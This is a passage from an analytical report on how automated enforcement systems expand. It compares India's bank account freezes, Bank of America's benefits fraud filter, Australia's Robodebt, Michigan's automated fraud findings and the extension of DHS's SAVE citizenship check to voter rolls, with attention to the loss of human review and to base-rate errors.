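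This growth is harder to date than New York's speed camera expansion. By 2024 the official procedure already allowed police to request either a lien or a full freeze, so the growth was in their use of full freezes. The court cases also can't show how common full freezes are, because someone with a lien on ₹500 has little reason to hire a lawyer.

### The authorities' case

In August 2026, the Karnataka High Court ruled that police do not need a magistrate's permission before freezing a bank account. Bhandarkar, in *Police need not obtain court permission before freezing bank accounts*, quotes Justice M Nagaprasanna: "In such crimes, money does not merely move; it flies". The judge reasoned that the money might pass through ten accounts or disappear before a magistrate approved a freeze. The case involved a digital gold company accused of taking unregulated deposits, not a small trader who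 had received a small amount of suspect money. The argument about speed still applies to ordinary cyber fraud, where much of the money passes through "mule accounts", which criminals use to move or launder it, often without the account holder's knowledge.

The scale of the fraud strengthens the argument. In a "digital arrest" scam, criminals pose as police or other officials and frighten victims into paying. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams* reports that a single federal investigation found 238 victims and transactions worth about ₹800 million. Complaints about these scams fell from 123,672 in 2024 to 58,249 in 2025, and to 16,377 in the first half of 2026. The amounts lost also fell substantially. Freezes may have contributed to these declines, but so may arrests, public warnings and tighter controls on phone numbers, and the totals don't show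 how much each contributed.

The amount of money victims get back is a better measure of what freezes achieve. By August 2026, authorities had restored ₹180.5 million in 36,290 cases, an average of about ₹5,000. That matters to people who would otherwise have got nothing, but the total is less than a quarter of the value of the transactions uncovered in that one investigation. Many victims also waited a long time, and *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that banks sometimes took weeks or months to return money that police had already traced and frozen.

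### Limits on freezes in India

Account holders and fraud victims often faced the same unresponsive officials. *Problem With CFCFRMS*, a LiveLaw commentary on the government's fraud management system, describes banks that say they can do nothing and police officers who rarely answer the phone. Some officers summon account holders to the station and still refuse to clear them. Victims learn that a bank is holding part of their money but can't get it released.

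On January 2, 2026, the home ministry issued a procedure for handling complaints about freezes and returning money to victims. That month, the Supreme Court agreed to consider a petition for uniform national rules. The Week's *SC agrees to examine plea for SOP on freezing de-freezing* (2026) reports that police in Tamil Nadu had allegedly frozen the petitioner's account without notice, and that the petitioner wanted authorities to tell account holders about a freeze within 24 hours.

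Several High Courts have since tried to limit freezes to the disputed sum. The Kerala High Court (2026) had already been doing so for some time, provided the bank did not suspect the account was being used for fraud. In Lucknow, the Allahabad High Court restored a businessman's access to his accounts except for a disputed ₹36,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Cybercrime probe cannot justify blanket debit freeze, says HC* (2026). The Rajasthan High Court went further and told investigators to record what connects an account to the offence. To freeze the whole account, they must also give the bank specific reasons, such as repeated suspicious transactions or signs of a mule account.

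Other rulings dealt with how a freeze begins and how long it lasts. Tangri (2026) reports in *Money In Bank Account Is Property Of Account Holder* that the Telangana High Court rejected indefinite freezes based only on portal alerts or informal electronic messages. These rulings are compatible with Karnataka's. Police can freeze an account within minutes, then reduce the freeze to a lien once they know how much money is in dispute.

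The new procedure has not solved the problem. In August the Supreme Court told the states to get the procedure's complaint and refund systems working quickly, and ordered the central bank to write rules for mule accounts within four weeks. In November the Allahabad High Court asked the government to find a solution for people whose accounts stay frozen indefinitely after criminals misuse their details (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Asks Centre To Find Solution To Indefinite Freezing*).

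On November 30 the Supreme Court gave banks 48 hours to release frozen money to a victim after an authority orders a refund, unless they explain in writing why they need longer. Roy adds in *Digital arrest scams* that the court asked the central bank to consider strengthening its proposed rules on banks' liability for failing to detect suspicious transactions. Such liability would encourage banks to catch more fraud but could also lead to more wrongful freezes. In the earlier example, doubling the cost of a missed fraud to $2,000 would lower the threshold for a freeze from 2 percent to 1 percent. Making banks pay for wrongful freezes as well would offset that drop.

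### Sanction and human review

| Axis | Bank of America, from September 2020 | India, before the limits of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Still the prevention of fraud | Possibly extended to disputes over services |
| Coverage | New claims, then more than 11,000 old ones | First recipients, then accounts further along the chain |
| Users | No change | No clear change |
| Sanction | Denial of a claim, then loss of the whole account as well | A hold on the disputed sum, then on the whole account |
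| Human review | None for claims that met an indicator | Varied, with some freezes based on little more than an alert |
| Duration | Until the holder proved their identity, which could take months | Often no end date |

Bank of America's fraud filter and India's account-freezing system both gained authority in several ways and lost none. The Bank of America filter is a clear case of mission creep, because the bank changed how it treated benefit claimants without telling the state agency that had hired it. In India, judges have compared full freezes with liens, which are narrower, but mostly after full freezes had become common.

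The American case also shows that removing human review and making a sanction heavier are separate changes, even when they happen together. From October 4 to December 2, 2020, Bank of America mistakenly left accounts open that it had meant to freeze, so claimants could still use their cards even though the bank denied their claims automatically. It froze most of the accounts on about December 17, after discovering the mistake. In March 2021, it switched from freezes to blocks, which were a lighter sanction, but it still didn't investigate the claims.

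The difference affects which remedy would help. Even if an investigator confirmed that the ₹980 in Madhya Pradesh came from a fraud, the owner would still need the court to release the other ₹25 million. A Californian whose claim the bank had wrongly denied needed someone to look at the evidence, because a working card would not have replaced $1,000 lost to a thief.

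## Automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan

Bank of America stopped investigating claims when it had more than its staff could handle, whereas the Australian government took investigators out of a check on welfare payments because it expected to recover far more money without them. The resulting scheme, Robodebt, raised debts from 2015 to 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving compensation, Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Michigan made a similar change to its unemployment system in 2013.

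### What investigators did before 2015

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the welfare agency run by the Department of Human Services. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, often as one figure for the whole financial year. If the two records disagreed, the recipient might have received too much.

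Most of what is known about the scheme comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had compared the two records for years. Each year it passed about 20,000 files to compliance officers, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department demanded repayment only after this review.

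The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that officers rarely averaged a person's income over several fortnights, and usually did so only when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested that the pay had been steady.

### Averaging a year's pay

In its May 2015 budget, the government adopted a plan to act on 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years between 2010 and 2013. That is about 289,000 a year, or 14 times as many as officers had been reviewing.

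The department could handle this many cases only because it stopped investigating each one. Instead, it treated the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. It sent the recipient a letter with instructions to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain it or accepted the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period of employment the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for any difference, often with a 10 percent penalty. The department could take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

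Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a financial year, then loses the job and properly claims benefits for the second half. They earned $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, but averaging over the year gives $1,000 in all 26.

As a simplified example, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The person correctly receives $6,500 over the second half of the year and owes nothing. But with an apparent income of $1,000 a fortnight, the entitlement would have been only $50, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. The penalty brings the debt to $6,435, almost everything the person received.

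Averaging over the correct dates would have avoided this mistake, because all $26,000 would have fallen in the first half of the year. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging also works for someone paid the same amount every fortnight. It is least reliable for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. This was a strong reason not to use averaging without further evidence, although the figure doesn't show how large the differences were.

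### The burden of proof

Recipients had to document pay from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

In pilots with 2,600 recipients in 2015, about 60 percent did not reply to the department's letters, far more than the budget had assumed. The department could therefore expect to average the income of most people it wrote to. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked.

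Replying could also lead to a false debt. The website asked people to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period. Many confirmed them because the annual total was right, but nobody had warned them that the software would average it.

### Growth in volume, years and penalties

The online system went into full operation in September 2016, and the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

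The government had meanwhile extended the scheme from three financial years to eight. A 2016 law removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, and in 2018 the government began charging interest on debts raised under the scheme. That June the minister, Michael Keenan, approved a proposal to stop people with these debts from leaving the country, and wrote, "We can go harder with this measure."

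Press reports about budget papers and leaked documents described plans to include other groups. The Canberra Times' *Families, pensioners and disabled next on Centrelink's hit list* reported plans to extend data matching to more than 2.5 million age pensioners and about 800,000 people on disability pensions. In *Robo-debt gets an expanded brief*, Sadler reported that the department would also check rent, dividends and other income from assets, and that it expected these checks to raise $980 million over three years.

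In August 2019, SBS's *Robodebt could target Indigenous welfare recipients in remote areas* described leaked documents about a possible expansion of Robodebt to 240,000 older Australians, 40,000 people in remote areas and 70,000 others whom Centrelink considered vulnerable. A spokesman denied that the government was considering online compliance for vulnerable people. Three months later, the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

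The government budgeted for the scheme to save $4.772 billion between 2014 and 2022. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved $406 million and cost $971 million, including the cost of winding it back, for a net loss of $565 million. One reason was that officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most promising files from each year and had probably found most of the money. Another was that the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

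### Five years of legal warnings

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* dates the department's first legal advice against averaging to November 2014, eight months before the scheme started.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Human Services removes all mention of averaging from the proposal to Cabinet |
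| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, tells the minister that averaging produces false debts | The minister adds a manual step but keeps averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging is not enough to prove a debt | Human Services does not appeal, and continues averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Social Services pays the bill but never has the advice finalised |
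| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for a debt under challenge in court | Human Services takes five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The minister learns of the advice in late October and announces a change in November |

The first of these responses kept ministers from making an informed decision. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that stated that the law needed to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a month later stated that no legislation was needed and that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Royal Commission found that this was false, and that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had changed.

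Ministers kept saying the scheme continued existing practice. The spokesman who denied the 2019 expansion added that income compliance dated from the 1980s. Income checks did go back that far, but officers in the earlier programmes had looked for evidence before demanding money. This is the kind of change Koops had in mind, in which a system seems to do more of the same while becoming something different. It also counts as creep when the test is what the people approving a power compare it with, because Cabinet approved the new process after officials told it there was nothing to compare.

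Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then supplied it along with a false explanation of how Human Services had dealt with the problem. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available, and ministers used the report to defend the scheme for two more years. In March 2019 the head of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section about legality from a second report. In the published version, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, the Ombudsman's office was "satisfied" that the department had evaluated and redesigned its processes.

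### How individual challenges ended the scheme

People could appeal to a tribunal, and several won because averaging did not prove what they had earned. Human Services recalculated those people's debts and otherwise ignored the decisions. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning which argument had worked.

The department tried the same approach in court. When a recipient named Masterton sued in February 2019, the department recalculated the debt as nil from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The Solicitor-General's opinion in September left the department without an arguable defence. In November the government settled Amato's case and accepted a Federal Court declaration that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. On November 19 it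 announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on that basis, and it closed the scheme on June 30, 2020.

A class action began on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for repayment, and the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. According to Beach, it had recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 people. The first settlement, which the court approved in 2021, added $112 million.

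The Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents that supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, the claimants would have had to show that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the harm they were likely to cause. Two members of the class sought to reopen the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a new one. Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it.

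The court did so on June 23, 2026. The government must pay up to $548.5 million on top of the 2021 settlement. Of this new amount, $475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750 without providing evidence, while those with larger losses can apply for individual assessment. The administrators expect to make the last payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

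The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them, and was confident there had been other such deaths. Under the new settlement, people can claim for psychiatric illness if a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated whether people referred to it by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It proposed no prosecutions, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly criticised that outcome.

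### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to determine whether people had committed fraud, a more serious accusation than owing a debt. When the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged a discrepancy in a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. As in Australia, people who never saw the questionnaire were at particular risk.

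Michigan law set the penalty at up to 400 percent, compared with Robodebt's 10 percent, so a person the system wrongly accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* notes that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

Between October 2013 and early August 2015, Michigan's system produced 53,633 fraud findings, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. It overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Fraud requires intent, so some of the people the state cleared may still have received too much in benefits by mistake.

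The state then widened its review to people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, including cases in which staff had played some part. By August 2017 it had examined more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70 percent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Most of the accusations that people had left undisputed were wrong, even though the penalties gave them a much stronger reason to object than YouTube uploaders have, and YouTube treats a low dispute rate as a sign that its copyright claims are accurate.

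The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised $20.8 million in refunds. It had settled a lawsuit over the computer's fraud findings in early 2017, and in its statement at the time, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. The Associated Press (2017) later reported that the agency could not reduce the penalties itself because the legislature had written them into law. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

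### Human review and investigation

Both governments were already looking for people who had received too much in benefits, so neither system needed a new purpose. The decisive change was to automate accusations that had previously required an investigation. The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt's automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes this finding in its review of another welfare system.

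This also expanded the Australian scheme's coverage. Its officers' limited time, rather than any law, had kept the department to 20,000 reviews a year and forced it to choose the cases with the strongest evidence. Once the department no longer needed an officer for each case, it had little reason to leave out the weaker ones.

Having a person involved was not enough to prevent false debts, however. In the second half of 2015, before the online system existed, staff handled Robodebt cases manually, but they followed the new rule and averaged the income of people who did not reply. The minister added a manual step in 2017, but the department still used averaging in 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations over the next three financial years. An employee who has to apply the averaging rule can catch a typing error but can't prevent a false debt. Officers working before the rule could prevent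 one because their job was to find out what the person had actually earned.

The Michigan figures also suggest that some staff involvement reduces wrongful fraud findings but does not prevent them. FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (May 2017) reported that the state had reviewed about half of 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement and reversed 44 percent, compared with 93 percent of those the computer had decided alone. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap. Michigan has since returned the decision to employees, who investigate before they find fraud.

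Robodebt kept relying on averaging for five years after the first legal warning, and for almost three years after the false debts became national news. Michigan's fully automatic findings lasted 22 months. The date of the first warning there is less clear, but FOX 17 was investigating false accusations by the spring of 2015, at least three months before the automatic findings stopped. People the system had already accused waited another two years for the state to finish its review.

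## A US benefits eligibility check extended to voter rolls

The Australian and Michigan schemes compared government records and put people under suspicion when the records disagreed. In 2025 the US government began offering states a similar check on their voters through Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) programme built to find out whether immigrants qualified for benefits.

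### How SAVE checked benefit applicants

SAVE is based on two laws, according to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). In 1986 Congress told the federal government to set up a system for verifying immigration status and make it available to every state. In 1996 Congress required the immigration service to answer any federal, state or local agency that asked about the citizenship or immigration status of "any individual" within its jurisdiction, "for any purpose authorized by law".

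An agency normally ran a query after someone applied for a benefit or licence. It entered the applicant's name, date of birth and a number from an immigration document, such as a green card. SAVE then searched the immigration records of DHS and two other departments. The system could handle only one case at a time.

If the records were inconclusive, SAVE prompted the agency to request additional verification. DHS staff then searched by hand, in paper files if necessary. The agency, not SAVE, decided whether the applicant got the benefit. The 1986 law also bars DHS from using the information for non-criminal immigration enforcement.

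States began checking voters with SAVE in 2005, under agreements with DHS. SAVE's old design made checking a whole roll impractical, because states often did not know a voter's immigration number and citizens born in the United States do not have one.

### The changes of 2025

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on elections on March 25, 2025. The order directed DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and directed the Social Security Administration (SSA) to open its databases to election officials. The two agencies signed a letter agreement on May 15, and DHS launched the new SAVE a week later.

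An election office can now look up a voter by full Social Security number or its last four digits, and can upload a spreadsheet of voters instead of entering them one at a time. SAVE now also covers people born in the United States, because SSA has records of them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) states that state and local agencies no longer pay for searches and that DHS plans to add searches by driver's licence number. Some oversight agencies can also view cases created by other agencies.

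SAVE first sends the voter's details to SSA, which reports whether they match its records, whether the person has died and what citizenship code it holds. If the code shows that the voter is a citizen, the search ends. If it suggests that the voter is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems and passes any unresolved case to an analyst. Without that number, the search stops, and the election office must find the number or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

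Human review has become weaker for some voters. According to DHS's notice, agencies using bulk upload "are not prompted to institute additional verification", although they may receive instructions from SAVE to resubmit a case with more information. A county clerk or the voter can end up doing the investigating instead of a DHS analyst.

Naturalised citizens are the most likely to need that investigation. Someone who got a Social Security number as a foreign worker and later became a citizen does not have to tell SSA until they request a new card or claim a benefit. Until then, SSA's records may still list them as a foreigner.

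DHS has also pressed states to use SAVE. Knutson (2026) reports in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* that DHS made some disaster and anti-terrorism funding conditional on states running their voter rolls through the system. The article appeared on Democracy Docket, a site that strongly opposes the programme. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reports that some state officials had found faulty data in SAVE.

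### Expansion by administrative notice

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency to publish a notice when it changes a system of personal records. The agency must notify Congress and give the public at least 30 days to comment on any new use of the information. DHS had published notices for earlier changes to SAVE. In 2025 it published the notice on October 31, more than five months after the launch and at least a month after opponents had sued. The modified system took effect on the day of publication, although the public had until December 1 to comment.

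Officials had described the new SAVE as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act in internal privacy documents from July and September 2025, which the district court quoted. They had also warned that inaccurate citizenship data from SSA "could cause incomplete or false results".

| Date | Step | Legal form | Axes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | A check of immigration status, open to all states | Act of Congress | Starting point |
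| 1996 | A duty to answer agencies' questions for any lawful purpose | Act of Congress | Purpose, users |
| 2005 | First checks of voters | Agreements between DHS and states | Purpose, users |
| May 2025 | Social Security searches, bulk uploads and coverage of US-born citizens | Executive order and a letter agreement | Coverage, human review |
| October and November 2025 | Public description of the new system | Notices from DHS and SSA | Formal record of changes already made |

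Congress has not voted on any of the steps since 1996. New York City had to persuade the state legislature each time it wanted more camera zones, whereas DHS needed only SSA's cooperation. Even a timely notice would have been a weaker check than a vote, because an agency has to invite objections but can go ahead despite them. 12 Secretaries of State (2025), including those of California and Michigan, opposed the expansion in their comments, as did the privacy group EPIC in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 15 Organizations* (2025). By the time they commented, states had been using the new SAVE for months.

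DHS's notice presented voter checks as an administrative clarification, "reinserting" a purpose listed in a 2011 notice. The notice therefore compares the new system with an earlier extension instead of the original 1986 benefits check. By the test applied to Sweden's 2007 surveillance law, that makes the change mission creep. The government can answer that Congress openly approved inquiries about "any individual" in 1996. But for almost three decades after that vote, SAVE could answer them only from immigration records, which generally didn't cover citizens born in the country.

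A second executive order, issued in 2026, tells DHS to send each state a list of its adult citizens without waiting for the state to ask. The National Constitution Center says the lists may draw on SAVE data. In August the Supreme Court let the order proceed while litigation continues, noting that states do not have to use the lists.

### Why a small error rate can produce mostly wrong flags

Suppose a state has a million registered voters, of whom 100 are not citizens. Its software flags 90 of those 100, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of citizens. The roll has 999,900 citizens, so even at this low error rate the software wrongly flags about 1,000 of them. Of the about 1,090 people it flags, 92 percent are citizens.

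Now suppose a benefits office runs the same software on a million applicants, of whom 100,000 have an immigration status that disqualifies them. The software correctly flags 90,000 people and wrongly flags 900, so only about 1 percent of its flags are wrong. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the base rate, the share of people checked who are ineligible, is different.

A check that works well for benefits can therefore be unreliable for voters, even if nobody changes the software. Most of the flags on this voter roll would be right only if the software wrongly flagged fewer than one citizen in about 11,000.

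### What the checks found

Texas had a lower error rate than the example. KERA News' *Texas flags more than 2,700 ‘potential noncitizens’ on voter rolls* (2025) reports that the state checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724, or about one in 6,600. Counties later confirmed that at least 578 of them were citizens, according to Knutson. That is 21 percent of the flags, but only about one in 31,000 of the voters checked. At the example's error rate, Texas would have wrongly flagged about 18,000 people.

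The figures also support the assumption that few voters are non-citizens. Even if all the other 2,146 people Texas flagged were non-citizens, they would be about 119 in every million voters.

Some of them are probably citizens too, because failing to answer a request for proof doesn't show that a voter is a foreigner. Texas asked four naturalised members of the groups suing DHS to prove their citizenship, and cancelled the registrations of the two who did not. Robodebt also treated a failure to reply as confirmation of what the records appeared to show.

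The risk is also much higher for naturalised citizens than the average. If Texas had 1.5 million naturalised voters and all 578 confirmed errors were among them, the error rate for that group would be about one in 2,600.

Texas could have caught some errors before involving voters. The Texas Tribune (2025) found that several flagged people had registered through the agency that issues driver's licences. In October 2025, the state told counties to investigate its list, but Votebeat (2026) reported the following May that Texas would check whether flagged voters had already given that agency proof of citizenship. "It would have made sense to have this from the beginning," Celia Israel, a Travis County official, said in an interview quoted by The Texas Tribune. SAVE had flagged 97 people in the county.

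Several other states have run their entire voter lists through SAVE. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that SAVE mistakenly flagged a number of foreign-born citizens. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5 are* (News From The States, 2026) describes an examination of the programme in which 22 percent of flagged people turned out to be citizens. That share is close to the Texas figure.

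A flag also does not show whether the person has voted. The Texas Secretary of State's *After Gaining Access to SAVE Database, Secretary Nelson Refers Potential Noncitizen Voting* (2025) announced that the state had referred for investigation 33 possible non-citizens who voted in November 2024. Fifield's *Inside Trump’s Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reported that federal agents in Minnesota, working on a wider search for illegal voting, obtained records on about 130 people, which led to one referral for prosecution. Five weeks before the midterm elections, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the national effort had not produced large purges.

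### The arguments for and against the new system

The Department of Justice argues that the old SAVE fell short of what the 1996 law requires because it could not verify most citizens. Five states, including Florida and Texas, had sued over this before the overhaul. States also have a legal duty to keep their voter rolls accurate. The department stresses that when SAVE cannot confirm someone's citizenship, it reports only that and never labels the person a non-citizen. Under the department's standard agreement, states are to seek more evidence and offer a hearing or other due process before removing a voter.

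The department adds that no court has found the new version less accurate than the old one. The new version may well be more accurate per search. But states can now check millions of voters they could not check before, so the number of citizens wrongly flagged can rise even if the error rate falls.

The department also told the Supreme Court that its opponents had shown harm to only four voters, although states had made 59.7 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026. Those four belonged to the organisations that sued, and Texas alone has at least 578 confirmed errors.

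Critics object to both the errors and the sharing of data. Singh (2026), in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, warns that misuse of the tool could disenfranchise Americans and reduce trust in elections. The privacy objection would stand even if SAVE made no mistakes. People gave SSA their details to get a Social Security number or claim benefits, and the Privacy Act generally requires their consent before an agency shares such records. The Act makes an exception for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the records. This compatibility requirement is an example of purpose limitation, a rule that data or powers granted for one purpose may not serve another.

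Congress passed the act after a public outcry over a 1960s proposal to combine agencies' records in a national data centre. In 1988 it amended the act and specified that the amendment did not authorise a "national data bank". Police had opened local licence plate records to federal immigration searches, and SAVE now supplies federal records to local election offices.

The legal dispute is largely about whether the 1996 law overrides these protections. Two of its subsections forbid restrictions on sharing citizenship or immigration information, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The government reads this as permission to use SSA's records. The subsection that requires DHS to answer questions does not contain that phrase, and the appeals court's majority saw little reason to think it implicitly overrode a confidentiality rule.

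### The lawsuits

On June 22, 2026, District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for the League of Women Voters and the other plaintiffs. Sooknanan found that the new SAVE violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions, and set the system aside. The government switched off the new features.

DHS soon had to switch some of the features back on for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio. It had settled those states' lawsuit in November 2025 by promising to keep Social Security searches and bulk uploads, and a federal court in Florida enforced the promise in July. DHS had introduced these features on its own authority, but the settlement allowed a court to require it to keep them.

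On September 4, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Sooknanan's order in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The Supreme Court suspended it three weeks later. According to Lotz's *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules* (2026), the majority reasoned that the order kept the government from using the programme it considered best suited to answering states' requests. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by two others, replied that harm to even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government.

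The ruling came 39 days before the midterms. Federal law bars most states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, so the ruling had little immediate effect on the rolls. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), states can keep using the new SAVE until the appeal and any further Supreme Court review are over.

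## What drove the expansions

DHS could extend SAVE to voter rolls because the change needed no new law and SSA already had the data. The other systems grew for different combinations of reasons. The table compares each system at its largest with the version people first accepted. "Grew" means more authority, which for human review means that people checked less. "Held" means no clear change.

| System | Purpose | Coverage | Users | Sanction | Human review | Duration |
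|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York speed cameras | Grew | Grew | Held | Grew | Held | Grew |
| US red light cameras, since their 2012 peak | Held | Shrank | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Licence plate readers | Grew | Grew | Grew, then partly shrank | Held | Held | Held, but shrank in some towns |
| British website blocking | Grew | Grew | Grew | Held | Grew | Held, but shrank for trade marks |
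| Italy's Piracy Shield | Grew | Grew | Grew | Held | Held | Held |
| Hash matching | Grew | Grew | Grew | Held | Held | Held |
| Bank of America's filter | Held | Grew | Held | Grew, then eased | Grew | Grew |
| India's account freezes | Possibly grew | Grew | Held | Grew | Varied | Grew |
| Robodebt | Held | Grew | Held | Grew | Grew | Grew |
| Michigan's fraud findings | Held | Unclear | Held | Held | Grew | Held |
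| SAVE | Grew | Grew | Grew | Changed in kind | Grew | Held |

Coverage grew in nine of the eleven systems. Plate readers, both blocking systems, hash matching and SAVE gained both new purposes and new users. New York's cameras, Bank of America's filter, India's freezes and Robodebt gained both heavier sanctions and longer durations. No system clearly gained both new users and a heavier sanction.

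Many of these labels are judgements, and eleven hand-picked cases can't establish a rule. A plausible reason for the split is that the first five systems are lists and databases, which anyone with access can put to another use, while the other four take or withhold people's money. The drivers of growth may therefore differ between the two groups.

### Cheap searches and reused equipment

A new use spreads easily when trying it takes little time or money. An officer can check in a few seconds where a pupil's parents drive, and a state can upload its voter roll to SAVE for free. But an easy new use does not always spread. New York's speed cameras produce millions of photographs a year that would interest the police, but the legal limits on using them have held.

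Buying equipment for one use can also create majority support for another. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) gives an example with street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. Three in ten voters in each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42 percent of the vote and fail. A proposal for cameras without it would get 56 percent and pass, because it would also win the 14 percent who oppose face recognition but accept the cost of cameras. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to cost disappears, and a proposal to add face recognition gets 60 percent.

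The voters who wanted only plain cameras helped bring about the outcome they were trying to avoid, even though nobody in the example changed their mind about privacy.

BT's child abuse filter is the clearest real case of existing equipment leading to a new use, because the judge who ordered BT to block Newzbin2 relied on the equipment BT already had. Such direct evidence is rare. Volokh decided against using historical case studies because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused the next. Website blocking could also spread without reuse, since Sky built a new system just for copyright orders.

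Social Security numbers have a longer history of reuse. Volokh cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who noted that the government promised when it introduced the numbers that they would not become national identity numbers. Once it had paid for the numbering system, other uses became tempting. SAVE can now use the numbers to check people born in the United States.

If expansion depends on cost, it should stall where the next use is expensive. The European network of DNA databases did stall, partly because countries had to replace incompatible software.

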